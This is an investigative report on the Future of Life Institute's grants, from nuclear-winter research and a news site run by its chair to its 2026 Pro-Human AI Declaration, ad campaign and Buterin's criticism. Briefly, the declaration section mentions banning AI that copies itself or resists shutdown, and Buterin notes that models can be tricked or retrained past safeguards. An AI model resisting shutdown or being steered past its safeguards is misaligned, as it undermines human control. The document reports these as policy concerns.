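Javorsky's model for regulation was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She said that before the FDA set standards, consumers could not tell safe medicines from useless or toxic ones, and that afterwards companies had to compete on safety. She acknowledged that the modern FDA has many problems. One of them, the high cost of drug trials, supports Mitchell's case, because it often leads small companies to sell a promising drug to a large one before the final stage of trials. The trials may make patients safer, but the industry's biggest firms have kept their advantage.

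Strict liability could have mixed effects too. Javorsky argued that dominant companies take large risks because society pays for the damage, so making them pay would remove an unfair advantage. But a company worth a trillion dollars can survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a startup, and insurers may refuse to cover small AI developers.

FLI's best answer to Mitchell is to regulate only the largest or most dangerous systems. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford an audit, and under Aguirre's plan a developer of a narrow medical tool might never need a licence. This would protect most small developers, but not those that rely on a large company's open model if the rules stopped that model's release. If regulators kept lowering Aguirre's caps on computing, the caps could also eventually cover models that a small company can afford to train.

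## What has FLI funded outside the three threats?

In a September 2022 call for proposals on its *Nuclear War Research* page, FLI said it was focusing on six subjects: advanced AI, military AI, nuclear war, biological risk, biodiversity and "new pro-social platforms". Four of these fall outside the three threats it stresses now, and power concentration was not on the list. FLI funded work on most of the six subjects.

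### Modelling a nuclear war

The call offered at least $3 million for research on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, especially nuclear winter. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and blocks sunlight for years. Harvests then fail even far from the fighting. FLI had just given its yearly Future of Life Award to eight people who helped discover nuclear winter.

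FLI wanted science and advocacy that could "compel policymakers" to reduce the risk of war, according to its *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022). The newsletter credits the eight with having convinced Reagan and Gorbachev to end the nuclear arms race. One of them, the climate scientist Alan Robock, is more modest. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) says that the findings "helped motivate" the two leaders. This is more plausible, because the ruinous expense of the arms race also gave them a reason to end it.

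FLI chose ten projects and posted them in May 2023. Five of them received a total of $1.97 million, so the whole program probably cost closer to $4 million than $3 million. FLI told applicants that it would pay through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so these grants don't appear on its tax returns.

The projects cover the damage from a war, from the bombing to the effects on harvests. One team is writing software for assembling lists of targets, arsenals and attack plans, along with a map that shows the public how a war could unfold. Another project estimates how many people the explosions would kill and how much smoke the fires would produce. A third simulates how fire would spread through real city layouts and calculates how high the smoke would rise.

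Francesco Pausata's team in Montreal received $450,000 for *Constraining Nuclear War Fire Emissions and their Impacts on the Climate System*. Earlier studies included only soot in their models, although a forest fire can emit more than ten times as much of other carbon particles as soot. Susan Solomon at MIT received $283,857 for *Halogen-catalyzed reactions on smoke destroy the ozone layer after regional nuclear war*. She is calculating how much more ozone would be lost because burning plastics and home insulation release chlorine and bromine. A related project examines how the resulting increase in ultraviolet light would affect crops and plankton.

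The other food projects start from a weakness in existing crop models. Scientists built most of these models to study global warming, so they handle drought well but frost and waterlogged soil badly. One team is fixing this in three models. Christian Folberth's group in Austria received $462,024 for *Advanced ensemble projections for indirect impacts of nuclear war*, which runs many crop models on the same wars and compares the results. Robock's group at Rutgers received $500,000, according to FLI's *Impacts of Nuclear War on Agriculture and Global Food Security* (2023). His team had estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through hunger. It planned to account for shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and to write software that nuclear states could use to estimate how many civilians their own war plans would kill.

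### What one team found

The clearest result so far comes from the University of Exeter, where James Haywood received $272,000 for *StratospHeric aerosol Impacts under Various nuclEaR conflict scenarios (SHIVER)* (2023). The resulting paper very probably came out of this grant, because it has the same investigator, climate model and region. Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, simulated a war near the border between Ukraine and Russia:

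| Effect in the first year | Size |
|---|---|
| Average temperature, Northern Hemisphere | about 1°C lower |
| Temperature in Russia | 5°C lower |
| Temperature in the United States | 4°C lower |
| Rain and snow on mid-latitude cropland | about 40% lower |

The disruption lasted about six years. Around 40% of the long-lived radioactive material fell in the Southern Hemisphere, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*.

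These numbers depend on how much smoke reaches the stratosphere, which the team assumed instead of calculating from the fires. The preprint of *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* puts it at five million tons, the figure researchers have long used for a war between India and Pakistan. Haywood's proposal to FLI had mentioned wars with as few as ten Hiroshima-sized warheads, which might well produce far less smoke. The university's phrase "even a small-scale nuclear conflict" therefore needs some caution. Robock and colleagues accept that the behaviour of fires in bombed cities is a key unknown, so FLI was right to fund work on fires as well as on climate.

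Estimates for food also vary. Robock and colleagues cite a study in which five million tons of smoke cut the world's output of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. Mulhollem reports in *Simulating the unthinkable* that a Pennsylvania State University team, using a different model and slightly more smoke, found a 7% fall in maize, and an 80% fall in the largest war it modeled. The two studies measured slightly different things, but the gap between their estimates is a good reason to fund Folberth's comparison.

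This may be the program where FLI's money made the most difference. Robock and colleagues say that key US federal agencies don't fund such studies. Robock has an obvious interest in saying so, but governments with nuclear weapons do have a motive to avoid the subject. Some nuclear strategists argue that dwelling on the humanitarian effects weakens deterrence, because enemies might conclude that the United States would never use its weapons. Nobody has yet identified a war plan that the FLI projects changed. A UN panel on the effects of nuclear war, due to publish in 2027, could give the projects a wider audience.

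### A news site run by FLI's chair

FLI has spent more on a news organisation, the Improve the News Foundation, than on work on nuclear war. FLI's tax filings list grants to the foundation of $3.25 million, $2.95 million (for 2022) and $2.1 million, a total of $8.3 million. Lightcone gave it about $8.0 million more in 2023 and 2024, bringing its share of Buterin's gift to about $16 million, four times what FLI offered for work on power concentration.

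The foundation runs a free website that gathers news coverage from outlets with different politics. Readers can move sliders to change the slant of the articles they see. Kindora lists work on public information as one of the main areas of FLI's giving, and such work fits the "pro-social platforms" on FLI's 2022 list. This section places the site outside the three threats because AI is only one of its subjects, alongside others such as politics, sport and weather. These grants could also be counted under power concentration, since FLI's definition of power includes control over what people read and watch.

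The foundation's president is Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, according to Improve the News' *Max Tegmark*. FLI's public safeguard is a conflict-of-interest policy that covers all five directors. Under an ordinary policy of this kind, Tegmark would declare his interest and leave the vote to others, as would Meia Chita-Tegmark because of their family relationship. That would leave three directors to decide whether to grant millions of dollars to their chair's other project, or only two on Lightcone's board of 2022.

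The contrast with the nuclear program is uncomfortable, even though founders often pay for their own projects and a news site for the general public was unlikely to win a research competition. Robock had to submit a full proposal to confidential outside reviewers, who ranked projects by impact per dollar, and he could normally expect at most $500,000. An outside review of Improve the News would answer most of the doubts if it included figures on how many people use the sliders and whether the site changes what they believe.

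### Biodiversity and hopeful futures

In 2022, FLI gave the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance $1.1 million for Wise Ancestors, which FLI's *2022 Grants* describes as a platform for "Conservation Challenges". These combine reading a species' DNA, storing biological samples and drawing on Indigenous knowledge. Frozen samples don't protect habitat, but they can't be collected after a species is gone. The grant is an odd fit with FLI's mission to steer powerful technology, although extinction is the kind of permanent loss that FLI worries about.

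FLI also helped Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pay for a director for five years. The centre said it could not have recruited one otherwise. Its recent work includes papers on extreme climate change and huge volcanic eruptions.

Other grants rest on the idea that people need a future to aim for as well as disasters to avoid. In 2023, FLI gave $290,000 to the Foresight Institute, which promotes ambitious technology. Part of this was for Existential Hope, a project that gathers people and resources around optimistic long-term visions. Kindora lists another $247,000 to Foresight for worldbuilding, in which people invent a detailed future society and work out how the world might get there.

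In 2022 FLI paid Hollywood, Health & Society, a University of Southern California program that advises scriptwriters, to teach them about nuclear weapons and careless uses of AI. The two organizations also helped launch a competition for television pilots set in a good future. FLI had seen from *Slaughterbots* what effect fiction could have. It gave its 2023 award to the makers of *WarGames* and *The Day After*, two 1983 films about nuclear war.

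In February 2024 the Futures program opened a call for papers on how AI would affect the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on matters such as poverty and health. It also opened a call for designs for global institutions to govern AI. That July FLI announced 16 grants for research on using AI safely to solve "specific, intractable problems".

These grants help FLI's campaign more than their subjects suggest. Research on what specialised systems can do for poverty or disease offers some test of FLI's claim that a moratorium on superintelligence would sacrifice little. If the best solutions needed the most general models, the research FLI funded would be evidence against its position.

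### The Swedish grant

FLI's interest in public education also led to its most embarrassing episode as a funder. In August 2022 it offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish online newspaper, as VICE World News reported. FLI's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) gives its side of the story:

- **August 2022:** FLI sends the foundation a letter of intent.
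- **November 2022:** After further checks, FLI tells the foundation that it will not make the grant.
- **15 December 2022:** A Swedish website asks FLI about the proposal.
- **13 January 2023:** The website publishes its article.
- **18 January 2023:** FLI publishes its statement.

FLI paid nothing. It said it had thought the newspaper was a right-of-centre critic of the establishment, and had noticed that the paper was one of the few in Sweden to oppose stationing nuclear weapons there. The later checks found the paper endorsing "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. FLI called such views "despicable".

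FLI's explanation of the letter is less satisfactory. It says a letter of intent is the fourth of seven steps, comes before the full checks and the contract, and is not binding. But FLI wrote in the letter that it had approved the grant and would send the money promptly once the foundation was registered. Most recipients would have taken that as a yes. Critics asked FLI to publish its November rejection, which would have proved that it rejected the grant before any journalist called.

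The ignorance is also hard to understand, because Tegmark, FLI's president, is Swedish-American and his brother had written articles for the newspaper. FLI said that the brother was never paid and that the proposal included no money for him. That answers the charge of nepotism, but it does not explain why nobody looked harder at the newspaper.

FLI promised to ask for more information about unfamiliar organisations, their staff and their history before moving to the later steps. It also promised more internal review, and outside review "in appropriate cases". The first change addresses the main fault, which was that FLI decided to give the money before properly checking who would get it. Vetting failed at the first stage but worked at the second. The sum was small, and the 2024 power concentration program used outside reviewers.

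### Has the range narrowed since 2023?

FLI highlights five institutional grants from 2022, and only one, for training AI policy researchers at Berkeley, was mainly about AI. A year later the balance had reversed. The table sorts the grants in FLI's 2023 annual report by their main subject and adds the nuclear projects, which FLI announced that year:

| Main subject | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
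| AI safety research | 6 | $4.62 million |
| AI policy, forecasting and public input | 7 | $2.53 million |
| Extreme risks in general | 2 | $1.15 million |
| Hopeful futures | 1 | $0.29 million |
| Nuclear war | 10 | $3 million or more |

AI received about 60% of the money, or 83% if the nuclear projects are excluded. FLI designed the nuclear program in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and it appears to be the last themed program in FLI's *Archives* on a subject other than AI.

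FLI still funds some work on nuclear and biological dangers, but now usually through projects about AI. In September 2024 it gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for an 18-month project on what AI means for nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, autonomous weapons and cyber security, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). In FLI's 2023 film *Artificial Escalation*, AI in the nuclear command system speeds up a crisis until the officers cannot follow it. The institutional grants on FLI's *2025 Grants* page include general support for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and a fellowship for careers in European AI policy.

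FLI started the Future of Life Foundation with $25 million. The foundation mainly incubates new organisations for beneficial AI, according to Longterm Wiki, rather than carrying on FLI's broader work. In 2025 it ran a fellowship for people building AI tools that help others reason and make decisions, a subject closer to that of Improve the News than to nuclear winter.

FLI had a sensible reason to narrow its range of grants, because AI improved much faster than most people expected, and a funder that believes superintelligence could end human control within years should not spread its money evenly over every danger. But nuclear weapons did not become safer in the meantime. New START, the last treaty limiting the largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

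Buterin says that before he gave the money, FLI showed him a roadmap that covered more than AI. The 2022 grants and the nuclear program fit such a plan fairly well, and so does Improve the News if the plan included better public information. The later grants fit it much less. Biological risk is the largest gap, even in the early years. It was on FLI's list in 2022, but it got no program comparable to the nuclear one, and none of FLI's 16 institutional grants in 2023 was mainly for work on it.

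## Why did FLI turn to mass campaigning, and why did its donor object?

For its first ten years, FLI mostly tried to persuade people with some power over technology, such as AI researchers, diplomats and company executives. Even *Slaughterbots*, which millions of people watched, supported a campaign aimed at diplomats in Geneva. In 2025 FLI began paying other groups to organise ordinary people. In early 2026 it bought television advertising and brought together a coalition of unions, churches and activists from the left and right. Buterin publicly objected nine days after the coalition published its principles.

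### Paying others to organise

The change began with FLI's call for proposals, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, whose first deadline was in February 2025. FLI offered up to $5 million to groups that would teach the public, or a particular community, about AI and get them to act. It expected to give each project $100,000 to $500,000, the same range it had expected for projects on power concentration.

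FLI thought the debate about AI had become "something of a closed shop" for executives, policymakers and think tanks. It believed that many lawmakers understood the risks but did not think their voters cared much, and that technology companies were lobbying them hard. Polls showed widespread worry, but worried people had no organisation to make lawmakers notice. FLI therefore preferred applicants who employed professional organisers and could apply lessons from other movements. It suggested large protests, social media campaigns, and work inside unions and religious groups, and warned that it was unlikely to fund anything "overly partisan".

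This strategy works only if people's worries about AI are close enough to FLI's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety. The research found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. A mass campaign would therefore have to start with something other than superintelligence.

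FLI funded 14 projects. Eight try to reach a particular group: three work with unions or workers, two with religious communities, and one each with parents, young people and artists. Three others warn directly about uncontrolled AI, and one of these promotes an international moratorium on scaling it up. Two challenge the power of technology companies, one of them through local policy fights in Sacramento. The last pays for talks between the United States, China and the EU on the safety of military AI, a subject at least as close to autonomous weapons as that of FLI's grant to the Federation of American Scientists. FLI's page does not list the amounts.

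FLI also made institutional grants that year to reach religious people, families and film audiences. It funded Organized Intelligence, a faith-based project in Utah, and HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company, which makes videos about AI for a general audience. Another grant paid for "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", a project evidently at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. FLI later adopted "pro-human" as its own slogan.

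### A private meeting and a public campaign

In January 2026 about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel at FLI's invitation. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, for The Verge, that they did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. She placed the meeting in early January, but a page about it on the website of Aguirre's essay gives 26 to 28 January. The participants listed on that page came from organisations as different as the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

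FLI did not invite AI companies. Javorsky told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because companies' views tended to take over any event they attended. FLI had invited them in 2017 to a conference at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind all endorsed the principles.

Aguirre gave Nguyen a bleaker explanation. He said that people who had once worked with FLI on safety were now running competing companies, and that the US government was backing them when it could have restrained them. If he is right, FLI had few people left to appeal to except the public. The 2023 letter did not make any leading lab pause, which gives his explanation some support.

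Aguirre opened the meeting by telling participants that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted regulation of AI. He later called the pro-human movement an "immune response" to Silicon Valley, which makes it sound more spontaneous than it was. At least seven of the organisations on the participants' page had received FLI grants, among them the Foresight Institute, the Center for AI Safety and HITRECORD. FLI also employed staff to build the coalition, including a theologian who works with religious groups and an organiser who works with unions. However, the big unions and churches have their own members and money, and FLI could not have bought their support with grants of this size.

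FLI began its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, two weeks after the meeting. FLI "could spend up to $8 million" on it, according to Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, though news reports describe it as an $8 million campaign. If FLI spends the full amount, the campaign will cost more than all its media and outreach work did in 2025.

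The advertisements started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, while several of these states were considering AI laws. FLI was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertising in North Carolina, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). In one advertisement, "Hands", FLI celebrates the hands that built America and argues that a machine cannot take pride in a hard day's work or teach a son right from wrong. The campaign's launch announcement covers jobs, children and intimate relationships, but does not mention superintelligence.

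### What the declaration asks for

FLI published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. The coalition had drafted the declaration's 33 principles at several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans, while FLI wrote the preamble. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a signature does not prove that someone supports all of them.

| Part of the declaration | Principles | Main demands | FLI threat it addresses |
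|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it; off-switches; independent oversight | Loss of control |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies or bailouts; widely shared benefits | Power concentration |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No emotional exploitation of children; mental health tests for chatbots; labels on AI content | None of the three |
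| Human agency and liberty | 6 | Privacy, free speech and no legal personhood for AI | Partly power concentration |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives | Could help with any of them |

Loss of control comes first and gets the most specific demands. The principle on superintelligence nearly repeats FLI's October 2025 statement. Another would forbid AI designed to copy itself, resist being shut down or "autonomously self-improve". Six months later, FLI took a demand about self-improvement to the United Nations. The word "autonomously" makes this principle a little clearer than some of FLI's later demands, since it seems to allow programmers to use AI for coding if they direct and check the work.

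The principles on power mostly concern companies. They cover monopolies, bailouts and companies' influence over their own regulators, but none mentions government surveillance, which FLI had mentioned alongside corporate power in its 2024 position. The principle on "AI loyalty" resembles Javorsky's idea of assistants with a duty to their users, but it covers only AI that does the work of professions such as law, medicine and finance.

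Autonomous weapons hardly appear, and the only mention of weapons is in the ban on designing AI that can control weapons of mass destruction. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show *War Room*, told Nguyen that people in New Orleans had quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, yet this did not become a separate principle. One principle applies "meaningful human control", a phrase from the weapons debate, to AI in general. A signatory could argue that this covers weapons, but a reader who did not know the phrase's history would probably miss the connection.

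The third part adds the most to FLI's older concerns. Its principles would protect family, friendship and faith communities, keep children from forming attachments that companies can exploit, and require AI to identify itself as artificial. These dangers do not require superintelligence, and many parents can already see them at home. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, spoke in support of FLI's advertising campaign and is listed among the participants in New Orleans.

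The principles protect jobs less than the campaign's language suggests. In the preamble, FLI warns of a "race to replace" people in most jobs, but none of the principles would stop an employer from replacing workers. Under the closest ones, everyone should share in AI's benefits, and decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support. Human dignity is also in the preamble but not in the principles.

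The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is connected to the largest US union federation, filled part of this gap with its own statement. It wants more collective bargaining, copyright protection, and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It also rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and stresses the technology's limits. FLI, by contrast, thinks AI may soon outdo people at almost everything, so the two organisations support many of the same rules for different reasons.

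### How might the coalition change FLI's priorities?

The declaration began with a little over 100 individual supporters and by December 2026 had 908, along with 313 organisations. The individuals include Bannon, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate Ralph Nader, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders have also signed. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has since signed too, although FLI had kept the industry out of the meeting.

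FLI first told The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed, but the signatory was the Tech Institute, a separate body. Meredith Whittaker's signature is better evidence of the coalition's breadth, because she has criticised both the technology companies and the hype about their products, whereas FLI in 2024 discouraged proposals that dismissed AI's rapid progress.

FLI also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. Eighty percent preferred human control with strong oversight and limits to fast, lightly regulated AI development. Sixty-nine percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone proved it safe. Trump voters supported most of these positions by large margins, though somewhat less than Harris voters did. This shows that FLI's ideas are not partisan, but few voters would choose against having humans in charge, and the main question did not mention trade-offs such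 as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead.

A coalition this broad can most easily campaign on what its members already agree on. In New Orleans, 94% of those present supported even the least popular principle, which suggests that the drafters had avoided hard disputes or settled them beforehand. The declaration has no principle on open-source models or on how countries would enforce a prohibition.

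FLI may also take on new work because of its partners' concerns. Five days after publishing the declaration, FLI announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies, at Governor Ron DeSantis's direction, to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions. Later issues of FLI's newsletter describe a new centre for AI litigation, a visit to Pope Leo XIV, and a brief that FLI filed in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI. This work may be useful, but little of it bears directly on superintelligence.

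FLI runs the risk that lawmakers will satisfy most of its partners without addressing its main concern. A state might pass a good law on chatbots and children, and the parents' groups could reasonably count that as a victory. FLI would still benefit, because officials who learn to test chatbots before release could later test more dangerous systems, but its allies might have less energy for the next campaign.

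The Pro-Human Assembly, which FLI held in Washington on 15 September, gave it some reason for optimism. More than 650 people attended, by FLI's count. The speakers included Bernie Sanders, Bannon and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, as Curi (2026) had reported in *Scoop* the day before. The aim was to persuade Congress to act faster to curb AI's effects, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly, according to Stan (2026) in *Hit the brakes*, though the timing doesn't show that the event persuaded her. Still, the coalition was clearly continuing to discuss slowing AI, even with its many other interests.

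### Buterin's objection

Buterin explained his disagreement in a long post on X on 13 March. He wrote that in 2021 FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" on biological, nuclear and AI risks. The roadmap also included work on peace and on what he called "pro-epistemics", which means helping people find the truth when others try to mislead them. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes much of the post.

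He said FLI had since gone through "an internal pivot" and made cultural and political action its main method. By his account, FLI justified the change by saying that artificial general intelligence was approaching quickly and someone had to counter the AI companies' large lobbying budgets. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before making them public, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest*, which reprints a CoinDesk report.

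Buterin thought that large, well-funded political campaigns could easily cause a backlash, or solve problems in a way that was "both authoritarian and fragile", though he was not accusing FLI of bad intentions. He gave the example of biological weapons, where, by his account, FLI mainly wants to build safeguards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. He considers this fragile because people can trick a model into answering, or retrain it to remove the safeguard.

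He was more worried that if safeguards kept failing, their supporters might decide to ban open-source AI, since anyone can alter an open model. They might then back "one good-guy AI company" and stop everyone else from catching up. He warned that this would turn the rest of the world into an enemy. He also pointed out that governments usually exempt their national security agencies from rules on dangerous technology, even though those agencies create some of the danger. He mentioned government laboratories that have leaked pathogens.

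Buterin prefers an approach he calls d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. It means speeding up technology that protects people without giving anyone power over them. He wants much of it to be open source, according to PANews' *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026). CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reported that he had recently put about $40 million into work such as secure hardware for better privacy and cybersecurity.

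He also called the declaration a "very good" philosophical path forward and liked that it could unite conservatives, progressives and libertarians, as well as America, Europe and China. He welcomed FLI's research on avoiding concentration of power. This praise fits awkwardly with his complaint, because the declaration came out of the same kind of cultural and political work he was criticising, and one of its principles is a prohibition on superintelligence. He seems to share the declaration's values but distrust large campaigns as a way of turning them into law.

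### Did FLI really change direction?

FLI was campaigning long before Buterin's gift, mostly against autonomous weapons. In 2021 it was better known for its letters and films than for its research grants.

But the 2026 campaigns differ in kind from the earlier ones, which were cheap and mostly aimed at experts or diplomats. FLI had not previously spent millions of dollars on advertising to influence state lawmakers or paid organisers to build a movement, so Buterin is right that its approach has changed. Whether political action is now FLI's "primary" method depends on the measure. In 2025 FLI spent over four times as much on grants as on media and outreach, although some of those grants also paid for campaigning. Its website and public statements, however, make it look much more like a campaign group.

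FLI broke no agreement, because Buterin had attached no conditions to his money. But a donor can fairly complain when an organisation does something quite different from what its roadmap led him to expect. FLI can answer that the plan dates from before ChatGPT, and that a sensible organisation would revise a plan about AI after the past five years. That is a good reason for spending more on AI and less on nuclear war, but a weaker one for choosing advertising over research, which FLI has to defend with its argument about company lobbying.

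FLI was already making that argument more than a year before Buterin complained, when it cited "enormous Big Tech influence and lobbying" in its call for proposals.

Some coverage made the dispute sound bigger than it was. CoinDesk reported that FLI was "now deploying hundreds of millions of dollars", but FLI's accounts show total spending of $46.2 million in 2025. The "$1 billion" in CoinDesk's headline also includes the coins that went to Covid relief in India.

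### Would FLI's approach lead where Buterin fears?

FLI already accepts part of Buterin's argument about safeguards, since its power concentration program paid the Center for AI Safety to look for more durable ones. Buterin must have been describing FLI's policy work on biological risk, because very little of its grant money goes to that area.

His prediction about a single dominant company does not fit FLI's record well. The declaration includes a principle against AI monopolies, and in November FLI's leaders publicly attacked Anthropic, the company most likely to be cast as the "good guy". But a government could adopt the licences FLI proposes while ignoring its views on competition.

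Enforcement seems a more serious problem for FLI than the one Buterin raised. If advanced chips needed regular permission to keep working, as Aguirre proposes, whoever gave that permission would have power over much of the world's computing. Buterin also supports secure hardware, but he wants it to protect its users, not to let an authority switch it off. Aguirre would presumably answer that such a system is less dangerous than a superintelligence nobody can stop.

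Buterin's point about national security is well founded. The EU's AI Act, which FLI lobbied for, does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A prohibition on superintelligence with the same exemption would not cover some of the organisations most eager to build it. The declaration does not address this problem, though FLI has called for an international treaty partly to do so.

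Defensive technology avoids many of these difficulties. Better ventilation slows the spread of any airborne disease, and secure software keeps out any attacker, without a regulator having to decide who is dangerous. It is much less clear what would defend people against a superintelligence that could find flaws in whatever they built. Buterin's approach therefore looks better if the main danger is people misusing AI, and FLI's if it is AI that nobody controls. New defences can also take years to build and spread, which is a serious weakness if superintelligence arrives soon.

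### What FLI may legally spend on politics

AI companies and their investors spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports rapid AI development and light regulation, had raised over $140 million with its affiliates by spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The venture capital firm a16z and its two founders gave all of the $25 million that the main fund raised in the first quarter.

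FLI cannot respond in the same way because it is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code and may not support or oppose candidates. Nguyen wrote that FLI also cannot campaign on ballot initiatives, but tax law generally treats such campaigning as lobbying, which charities may do within limits.

The limit on a charity's lobbying depends on which of two rules it chooses. The default rule says only, and vaguely, that lobbying must not be a "substantial" part of its work. Under the alternative, a charity may spend a share of its budget on lobbying, starting at 20% of the first $500,000 and falling to 5% of anything above $1.5 million. The maximum is $1 million a year, which a charity reaches when its budget is $17 million. Cumming gave FLI's limit as $1 million, so FLI has presumably chosen the second rule.

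Only a quarter of that sum, $250,000, can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact lawmakers about particular legislation. FLI can spend up to $8 million on Protect What's Human because the definition is narrow. An advertisement normally counts only if it refers to a specific bill or proposal, takes a position on it and encourages viewers to act. A general appeal for "commonsense safety standards" does not count, even if FLI shows it in a state that is about to vote on AI. People can also sign up for action alerts on FLI's *Protect what's human* page, and one asking them to write to a senator about a bill would count towards the limit.

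FLI's reported lobbying is well below the maximum. Its US filings total about $450,000 through March 2026, according to Congress.wiki, a website that summarises them. That is less than half of what FLI planned to spend on advertising in North Carolina alone. FLI has hired the law firm Dentons, and the lobbyists listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* include a former assistant to two Democratic senators.

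Longterm Wiki describes FLI's newer affiliate, Future of Life Action and Research (FLARE), as its advocacy arm under section 501(c)(4), which covers groups that, unlike FLI, may lobby without a spending limit and give some support to candidates. FLI could not escape its own $1 million lobbying limit by passing Buterin's money to FLARE. It would have to restrict the grant to charitable purposes or count any money available for lobbying against that limit, and none of the grant could support a candidate. Money from other donors would not face these restrictions. Groups of this type generally do not have to name their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises this lack of disclosure when the groups pass money on to election funds.

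Other groups that favour AI safety rules already spend money on elections. One of them, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). FLI is therefore not the only counterweight to the industry, though its argument for campaigning might suggest it is. But Public First Action's only disclosed donor in the spring was Anthropic, which had given it $20 million. FLI refuses Anthropic's money, so it can campaign against that company too.

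## How closely do the grants match the campaigns?

Public records give both an amount and a purpose for about $20 million of FLI's outside grants from 2021 to 2025. A third of that money went to work on loss of control and 15% to work on power concentration. None of it went to a project mainly about autonomous weapons. At least another $25 million, nearly all of it in 2025, went to recipients or purposes that the records do not identify, so these shares cover less than half of FLI's giving.

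### How the sorting works

An outside grant here is one whose recipient shares no director or executive with FLI. This excludes grants to the Lightcone Foundation, the Future of Life Foundation, Improve the News (whose president is Tegmark) and Wise Ancestors (which has Aguirre on its board).

The amounts come from FLI's tax returns for 2021 to 2024, its annual reports and its grant pages. Where a tax return lists the outside recipient, the table below uses the return's figure and tax year. Otherwise it uses the figure and year from FLI's annual reports or grant pages. The table therefore shows $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists in 2024, although the whole award was $1.5 million. The other half probably belongs to 2025.

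For the nuclear war projects, this section uses the amounts FLI announced in 2023. It leaves out the $912,125 that FLI's tax returns show was paid through CAF America, a charity that passes donations to recipients abroad, because most of that money funded the same projects and would be counted twice.

Kindora misdates many of FLI's grants, so the years given here are based on the yearly totals and Grantable's grant counts. Grantable counts three grants on FLI's return for 2021, five for 2022, four for 2023 and twelve for 2024.

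Each grant goes in one row, according to the purpose FLI gave for it. A grant from a themed program goes under the program's subject, and general support goes under the subject of the recipient's main work. Grants for AI policy, journalism or public involvement have their own row because they often cover several dangers.

| Main subject ($ million) | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total | Share of sorted money |
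|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.16 | 4.62 | 1.88 | unknown | 6.66 | 33% |
| Autonomous weapons | none found | none found | none found | none found | 0 | 0% |
| Power concentration | none found | none found | none found | 2.92 | 2.92 | 15% |
| Public engagement and AI policy across threats | 0.57 | 2.56 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 4.43 | 22% |
| Other subjects | 2.17 | 3.41 | 0.35 | unknown | 5.92 | 30% |
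| **All sorted grants** | **2.90** | **10.59** | **3.03** | **3.40** | **19.92** | **100%** |
| One grant with five purposes | – | – | 2.47 | – | 2.47 | – |
| Recipient or amount unknown | 0.15 | 0.51 | 1.17 | 23.32 | 25.16 | – |

The grant with five purposes went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2024. According to the tax return on Civic Intelligence, it paid for the youth group Encode, the journalism funder Tarbell, The Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project and more research on nuclear war. The return does not list the amount for each purpose.

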